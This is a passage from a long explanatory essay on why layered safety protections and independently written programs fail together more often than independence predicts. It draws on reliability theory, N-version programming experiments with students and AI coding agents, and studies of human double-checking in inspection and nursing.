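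A long record without failures can even make a bad assumption look well tested. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate that the three-version system fails once in about 3 billion hours, which is over 300 times too optimistic. By the 3/n rule, a century without a joint failure supports only the claim that joint failures happen at most once in about 290,000 hours.

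Experiments on programs that fail often enough to study don't settle the matter, because programs that almost never fail may behave differently. Butler and Finelli conclude that an experiment can refute a model of joint failure but can never confirm it at these very low rates. For hardware, they find it reasonable to assume that electrically isolated processors wear out independently, although nobody can test that either. For design mistakes, they see hope only in a new formula for system failure whose terms people could estimate with a moderate amount of testing.

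### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a formula of roughly this kind for one special design. In the early 1990s, one of them had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the channel was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, and it might have no design faults.

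Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however many demands it meets. (They leave out hardware that wears out, which engineers understand better.) Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof is short:

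1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. Assume this worst case.
4. The system's failure probability is then the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. B's imperfection is a fixed property that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we already know pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The probability in step 4 is therefore pA × pB.

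This doesn't require the failures to be independent, because step 3 already assumes the strongest possible dependence between them. The independence in step 5 is between A failing and B having been built without faults. Under the difficulty models described above, a demand that defeats A is more likely to defeat B as well, but it can't create a fault in B if B has none.

Suppose that A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. Among 100 power stations, each with its own B built by the same process, 99 would have a perfect B and a system that never fails. In the other one, the system fails at most as often as A, on 1 demand in 1,000. The average across all 100 is therefore at most 1 failure in 100,000 demands. Now suppose instead that every B has faults and fails on 1 demand in 100. The product of the two failure probabilities is still 1 in 100,000, but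 the system can fail more often than that. If all of A's failures occur on demands where B also fails, the system fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

The 1 in 100,000 is still an average over two possibilities. A particular station probably has a system that never fails, but it may have one that fails a hundred times as often as the average. Its failure rate won't approach the average over years of operation, because the station keeps the same B. If an operator copies one design of B to every station, the copies are either all perfect or all imperfect.

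The result also applies only where someone can plausibly claim that one layer is perfect. It doesn't help the diver, because the reserve, the buddy and the ascent will each certainly fail sometimes. Better candidates are simple monitors that watch complex aircraft systems, and plain hardware circuits that back up the software in some pacemakers. For a simple channel with thorough mathematical verification, Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience of assigning such numbers. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the builders then have to replace the whole channel.

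Even a perfect channel can do harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to detect. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor reset part of the aircraft's electronics and blanked their instrument displays. The monitor was working as specified. Its designers had set it to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

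### Correlated doubts about the two numbers

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the uncertainties may be correlated. If A fails repeatedly in testing, an assessor may wonder whether its designers misunderstood what a safe shutdown requires, and B's designers may have made the same mistake.

Here is an invented example. An assessor is 90 per cent sure that the engineers understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000. If they didn't, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 2. The assessor's average for pA is 0.00109 and for pB is 0.0509, and multiplying these gives about 1 in 18,000. But the assessor should multiply within each case first and then average:

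0.9 × (0.0001 × 0.001) + 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The product of the averages is nine times too small. Littlewood and Rushby removed the correlation between failures on the same demand, but a correlation between the assessor's doubts can cause a similar underestimate.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubt into a separate number, C, the probability of a mistake that makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The limit becomes roughly C + pA × pB, where pA and pB are now the assessor's averages. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, this comes to 1 in 50,000. Improving both channels until pA and pB are each 1 in 10,000 would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 1 in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby accept that C is hard to estimate, and say the result could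 mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that the method is too crude to support them.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating C. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and equally confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The product can exceed 1 in 10 million only if at least one of these claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5 + 5 = 10 per cent, however the two doubts are related. So the assessor can be at least 90 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10 million.

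That still leaves up to a 10 per cent chance of something worse, and the assessor hasn't said how much worse. In the worst case, there is a 5 per cent chance that both claims are wrong together, and then A always fails and B is always imperfect. An assessor who has to give a single probability of failure on the next demand can therefore guarantee only about 1 in 20. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 1 in 1,000 and pB below 1 in 10, the guaranteed figure falls to about 5 in a million. That figure depends mostly on the two limits the assessor claims to be certain about.

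Zhao and colleagues take up a different problem, which is how testing could make anyone more confident that B is perfect. With only a few weak starting beliefs, it may not help at all, because even an endless clean record can't distinguish a perfect channel from one with a minute failure probability. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny level ε. If a reactor's protection system meets 100 demands in its life, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failures. The limit on system failure becomes

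ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

Clean tests can now raise confidence, though slowly. In one example, with ε at 1 in a million, the assessor initially believes that at least 22 per cent of channels built this way are perfect. The assessor can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 78 in a million. This bound falls to 74 in a million after 100,000 clean tests of B, and reaches 1 in a million only after 10 million. If the assessor had started with 90 per cent instead of 22, the bound would have been 11 in a million after a single test. The starting belief matters more than any amount of testing a real project could carry out.

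A reviewer of the paper made much the same complaint. The reviewer argued that assessors who can't describe their full beliefs about a failure probability are still speculating when they give two or three points on the curve, and that they face the same legal consequences if they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method requires close to the minimum, and that an assessor who can't supply even that should refuse to make a claim.

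Many engineers simply choose a pessimistic failure probability for each channel, multiply these, and hope that the pessimism outweighs any dependence. Zhao and colleagues know of no rigorous way to trade pessimism against dependence. In the beta-factor example above, dependence made the probability that both channels fail 100 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. Tripling both individual probabilities would have raised the product only ninefold.

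### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is correct. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

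Take a computed risk of 1 in a billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it is:

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 = 0.000000000999
- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Even if a refined calculation reduced the first line to zero, the total would fall by only 0.1 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and treats such a figure as far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong.

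Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Most serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so their true rate should be higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The model behind an argument can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

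The accepted manuscript of Littlewood and Povyakalo's paper contains another theorem, which gives an incorrect limit. It applies to an assessor with the same 95 per cent beliefs whose average estimates are also below 1 in 100,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. In the worked example, it limits the system's failure probability to 2 in a million. But the theorem's conditions allow this assessor to believe there is a 9 in a million chance of a shared mistake that makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. That belief alone puts the system's failure probability above the limit. Zhao and colleagues' version of the theorem, with nearly the same inputs, gives a limit of 302 in a million.

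A second argument for the same conclusion can help. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But this calculation treats arguments like layers of equipment, and two arguments that rely on the same physics, or come from the same authors, may share a flaw.

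### The risk if the argument is wrong

The best reply to Ord and colleagues is that the last number in their example is itself a guess. They admit that "we really have very little idea" what the risk of catastrophe would be if a collider's safety argument failed. Yet the answer depends almost entirely on it. With the other two numbers held fixed:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
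|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't mean that the danger is real. An influential analysis of an earlier collider put the risk of creating a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was lower, at 1 in a trillion per year. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects more generally to assigning a substantial probability to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence.

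But anyone who accepts the reported 1 in a billion is also guessing. If 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed, the reported figure is roughly right only if the risk given a flaw is well below 1 in a million, and they would have to defend that assumption too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Ord and colleagues therefore have a strong case against taking the 1 in a billion at face value, but a much weaker one for replacing it with 1 in a million.

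Layers of protection are a better case than colliders, because an analyst can often say something about the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose that the diver's only doubtful assumption is independence. If it fails, the risk can't exceed one death in 500,000 dives, and the example with trapped and panicking divers gave one in 1.2 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the dive is like that example, and otherwise the layers are independent, the overall risk is

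0.9 × 1/25,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,200,000 = about 1 in 8.4 million

This is three times the simple product, and 70 per cent of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the layers aren't independent. The ceiling of one in 500,000 holds only if the club's estimates of the rate of gas loss and the reserve's failure rate are right, and it doesn't cover kinds of accident left out of the calculation.

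## Experiments with independently written programs

A diving club would need 25 million dives to observe 2,500 gas losses and find out which layers fail together. Even in 1984, a computer could run a program through a million demands in a few hundred hours. A tester can also run every version of the program on the same demands, and so learn how a backup would have done without waiting for the first version to fail. The versions share no parts and don't wear out, flood or distract one another, so if they fail on the same inputs, the cause must be the task or how people approached it.

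Multiversion programming was already in use by then. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg. Supporters argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because comparing the versions' outputs or voting on them would compensate. Somebody suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The supporters' argument depended on the versions rarely failing together, which nobody had properly tested.

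### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other.

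Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different 200 for each version, because using the same set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Then they ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and counted a run as a failure if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The versions did well individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases, and the average was 702 failures per million cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight versions failed.

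Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above that prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen level. That gap implies a prediction of about 126 joint failures. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), recalculates the prediction from the versions' failure counts and gets 127. The versions therefore failed together about ten times as often as they would have by chance.

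Some pairs did much worse than that. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.3. Instead, version 20 failed on every case that version 8 got wrong. In the chain rule, version 20's failure probability would be 0.09 per cent overall but 100 per cent given that version 8 had failed. A system that failed only when both did would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone, so joint failure reached the upper limit derived earlier. Pairs that included one of the six perfect versions never failed together.

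One of the shared mistakes was in the code that checks whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees. This made one version fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231. If the two faults had caused failures independently, we would expect one joint failure in about 117 million cases.

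The two programs contained the same mistake but had different failure counts because they used the angle differently elsewhere. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different mistakes could also make versions fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the calculation. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of varying difficulty predicts this.

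### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent multiversion programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the criticism was about the quality of the programming. Avizienis thought that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent in one of UCLA's own experiments (though the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard). UCLA had also used students. The most experienced real-time programmer in Knight and Leveson's group had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that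 person's version shared several faults with other versions.

The critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but pointed out that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 cases were meant only to screen out unsuitable programs. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have made the failures independent. In another experiment, by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall, extensive testing was not likely to find the faults that caused correlated failures, possibly because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

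UCLA's most direct counterevidence came from an experiment with six versions of a flight-control program. The programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. This count didn't test whether the versions failed independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also objected that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and some of the intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ.

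Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson counted the system as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed, because a system that gives no answer has also failed. Whether giving no answer counts as a failure probably depends on the system.

In Gothenburg, the railway signals turn red if the two programs disagree, because a stopped train is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs another way to handle disagreement. If the output is only yes or no, two programs that are both wrong always give the same answer, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

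Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of independence. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of their critics, later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence.

The critics had a stronger argument about how much a careful process can achieve. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares the experiments. In NASA's, a vote among three versions failed only about four times less often than a single version. In a later flight-control experiment that followed UCLA's rules, a three-version vote failed 13 times less often, or 58 times if the voting system could also correct errors. After another round of acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so every group of three gave the right answer. But by then a single version picked at random would probably have been right too. Bishop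 concludes that we can be most confident in diversity when the versions are already unlikely to contain design faults.

### The same experiment with AI-written programs

In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. Twenty-three AI models, running in five agent systems, each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random cases. Of those 48, 27 never failed. But there were 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

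Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty versions checked this using the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have used the smallest circle that contains them. The difference is large when the points are nearly in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the work of several agent systems.

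The experiment also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, taking each group's majority answer. On average, a group failed 131 times per million cases, compared with 387 for a single version, so voting cut failures by about two thirds.

If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures far more. The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs, so the 115.36 expected joint failures average about 0.1 per pair per million cases. Each voting group contains three pairs, so its expected failure rate is about 0.3 per million. The actual rate, 131 per million, was more than 400 times higher.

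The same calculation works for the 1986 data:

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one version | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures per million expected from a vote of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
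| Failures per million observed from a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The AI agents wrote better individual programs than the students did, but a vote among three of the agents' programs failed more than three times as often because many of them failed on the same cases. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the agents' 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases and one other pair failed together on 10 more. This pattern gives the 429 joint failures, the average of 131 failures per group of three, and the number of groups that never failed.

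Voting hardly helped on those 419 cases. A version picked at random was one of the 18 about 38 per cent of the time, and a group of three contained at least two of them 31 per cent of the time, so voting reduced average failures on these cases only from 157 per million to 131. Voting almost eliminated the other 230 failures per million, because they rarely occurred in two versions at once. Most of those 230 came from one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Without that version, voting would have reduced average failures only from 173 per million to 123.

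### Results from other programming tasks

Both experiments used the same task, and Bishop suggests that this task may be close to a worst case. Many of the launch conditions are true if any set of radar points meets some test. A program that gets one set wrong still gives the right answer if another set passes, so its mistake shows only on inputs where no other set passes. Because those inputs are the same for every version, two programs can fail together even if their internal errors are unrelated. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. The effect can't be the whole explanation, because there was little scope for it in NASA's experiment, where many joint failures still occurred.

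*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, and took majority votes among groups of three and five.

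They then measured the improvement from voting as a fraction of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The fraction was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, but only 0.27 and 0.24 when all the programs came from one model. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, than on ordinary ones.

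The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97 when their programs voted together, but GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone, so using the better program would have been more reliable than adding redundancy. The study did not test the largest models. Among those it tested, the stronger models had failures that overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models might do better.

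A figure of 0.43 sounds much less damaging to the independence assumption than a failure rate 400 times too high because the two numbers measure different things. On Nogueira and colleagues' measure, the June experiment achieved 0.66 of the possible gain, because voting removed 256 of the 387 failures per million and independence would have removed nearly all of them. The 1986 experiment achieved 0.95, yet the remaining failures were still over 30 times as common as independence predicts. That gain may satisfy someone who only wants fewer failures, but estimating the risk of a catastrophe requires knowing how many failures remain, which multiplying the programs' failure rates badly underestimates.

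Pairing programs from very different programmers can make them less likely to fail together. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, also from July 2026, paired AI-written programs and older human-written ones from an online programming contest, so that the system failed only if both programs did. On one problem, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 cases, pairing two human-written programs made failure 212 times rarer, pairing two AI-written ones made it 119 times rarer, and pairing one of each made it 407 times rarer. If the failures were independent, any of these pairs would have made it 100,000 times rarer. In an earlier study, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) examined 36,123 programs written to a single specification.

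Mixed pairs help because people and AI models find different inputs difficult. In another problem, the program takes two whole numbers and performs a calculation over the range between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, human-written programs failed about 43 per cent of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed about 2.5 per cent of the time. The test cases pair every number from 1 to 100 with every number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of them. The human programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from smaller, freely downloadable AI models also did badly on these cases.

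On this problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible. It appeared only in some groups of programs, and the estimates for the most reliable groups are uncertain because a single kind of fault can dominate them. The most extreme result, a 2.9-million-fold improvement, came from pairing human-written programs with those of the weaker AI models. The study calls this figure deceptive, since nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human-written program.

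### Beyond small programs

These experiments probably leave out one of the most important shared causes, a mistake in the specification. Every version of the launch program followed the same specification, and so did the reference program that decided which answers were right. If the specification had been wrong, all the versions would have made the same mistake and still passed. Bishop describes a project in which experienced teams with good quality control in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a reactor protection system. Every fault found by comparing their programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

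The students' programs were also small, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson note that many of the faults in large systems are in the connections between components, and they limit their result to duplicating small, critical pieces of a system.

For hardware, the error could be larger or smaller than for programs. Unlike programs, two pumps can wear out at different times for unrelated reasons, which makes independence more plausible. But pumps can also share a power supply, a flooded room or a maintenance crew, and the experiments deliberately excluded such shared causes. The factors of 30 and 400 therefore can't be applied to a reactor or a reserve cylinder.

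These results can't be applied to a dive buddy either, because a person who knows that somebody else is checking may check less carefully, while a program does the same calculation with or without a backup.

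## Experiments with people as backups

In an emergency, people who believe that somebody else will act may be slower to act themselves.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on students in New York. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a tape recording, then began to stammer and choke as if having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people, also recordings, could hear it too. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the students couldn't find out whether anybody had gone for help.

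| Listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, that chance is 85 per cent for one listener, 86 for two and 84 for five. The extra listeners therefore did not make help more likely by the end of the seizure. An analyst who had tested people only on their own would have expected a group of five to fail the victim about 1 time in 13,000. At the response rate of students who thought four others were listening, the group would fail about 1 time in 6.

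This error comes from using a failure rate measured on people who had no backup, not from correlation, because the formula treats the five listeners as independent. Littlewood and colleagues' rule that a second channel can't make a system worse assumes that the first channel keeps working as before, which may not be true of people.

The delay could matter as much as the failures. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had reported the seizure, but none of those in the largest group had. Within six minutes, 62 per cent of the largest group had reported it. That rate would be enough for at least one of five listeners to help almost every time, but a diver without gas can't wait that long.

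These groups were small, and later research has found limits to the effect. A 2011 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Peter Fischer found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. Those bystanders could see each other, unlike the students. A dive buddy also has an assigned duty to help, so the students' figures probably exaggerate how often a buddy who knows about an emergency would do nothing, though they don't cover a buddy who hasn't noticed it.

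### Watching for a rare fault

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan counts such shirking among the reasons redundancy can work less well than expected. Dietlind Cymek measured social loafing in two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system that occasionally failed. Some worked alone and others had a partner.

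Participants who believed that only the team's result would count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

Loafing could cancel the benefit of a partner. Suppose that a person working alone finds 80 per cent of failures. Two such people, if independent, would find 96 per cent between them. If loafing makes each find 25 per cent fewer, or 60 per cent of the failures, together they find 84 per cent. The gain from adding a partner then falls from 16 percentage points to 4, which an experiment could easily fail to detect. Any tendency to overlook the same failures would reduce the gain further.

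A robot partner can have this effect too. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, and the experimenters had scripted the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then five defects went unmarked.

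Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. A person's chance of missing a defect therefore rose from 15 to 34 per cent. Both groups saw the same five defects, so the increase can't be because the robot had left the hard ones for the second group. A real robot would add to the problem by leaving harder defects for people to find.

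The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects in the whole session, or about 5 per cent. Multiplying this by the miss rate of people working alone suggests that 0.8 per cent of defects would get past both inspectors. The actual figure was about 1.8 per cent. This small experiment depends on five defects, but it measures exactly the conditional failure rate that the chain rule requires.

The two groups spent equal time on the boards, uncovered equal areas with the mouse and reported equal effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot were looking without really taking in what they saw. If so, a company that audited its inspectors by timing them on each board wouldn't notice the difference.

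### Hiding the first person's answer

The robot's marks showed the students what the first inspector had found. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether hiding this information helps. Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. About 1 image in 10 contained an E. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone, as a first inspector, or as a second inspector who couldn't see the first one's marks.

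The members of the pairs individually found 50 and 46 per cent of the targets, and together they found 71 per cent. Two independent people with those rates would find 73 per cent, so the members' failures were nearly independent, at least for inspectors who miss about half of the targets. People working alone found 40 per cent, and their lower rate may be due to chance. Two independent inspectors at that rate would find 64 per cent, so using it as the baseline would make the pairs seem better than independence predicts. The failures may not be nearly independent for inspectors who miss 1 in 100, because their few misses might be concentrated on the hardest images.

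In a second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors could see what they believed were their partner's marks. These were accurate until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. After the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 34 per cent of the targets and people working alone found 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Pairs still did much better than single inspectors.

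Cymek had seen a much larger drop in effort in an earlier experiment, in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time and the second inspectors could see a reliable partner's answers. Pairs still found more defects than single people. Loafing seems most likely when people are busy, their partner is nearly always right, and nobody will find out how well each of them did. A dive buddy is often in this position, with their own dive to manage and a partner who almost never needs help.

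Cymek's results are more favourable to second checkers than much of the older research. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. Companies still rely on such checks, and *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides) notes that operators of hazardous plants sometimes claim credit for them in a formal safety case, despite the lack of evidence that they work.

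### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide the largest test of two-person checking, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. The check is usually supposed to be independent, which NursingCenter (2019) defines as two people checking separately, with neither knowing the other's result. In a primed check, the nurses work together, so the first might announce the drug and dose while the second looks at the syringe expecting to see that drug and dose.

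Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that some tasks can't be checked fully independently. A second nurse can count pills or calculate a dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. But comparing a label with a prescription means reading one of them first, which creates an expectation about the other. Two nurses also work with the same confusing labels on the same noisy ward, which can cause both to make the same mistake.

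Independent checks seem to work better than joint ones. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking in a simulation with two planted errors. All 21 pairs in the double-check group caught a wrong vial, compared with about half of the single-check group. But only 7 of the 21 double-check pairs noticed that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group, and this difference wasn't statistically significant.

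Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that catching the two errors required different skills. A nurse could spot the wrong vial by comparing it with the prescription, but the wrong dose matched the prescription, so spotting it required knowing the correct dose. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the dose error. A single failure probability for "the second nurse" would hide this difference, much as a program's average failure rate hides the inputs that most programmers get wrong.

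On real wards, nurses often do a different check from the one the rules require. In research published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. As Westbrook (2026) recounts in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, or nearly 70 per cent. The nurses did one for 36 of them, about 1 per cent. Another 93 per cent of the 3,563 got a primed check.

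Where the rules required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that got one and 71 per 100 that didn't. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for timing. Where the check was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to do one and 37 when they didn't. Nurses may ask for a check when they have a particular doubt, which would give the second nurse something definite to look for. But this was an observational study, so the doses that got a voluntary check may have differed in other ways. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

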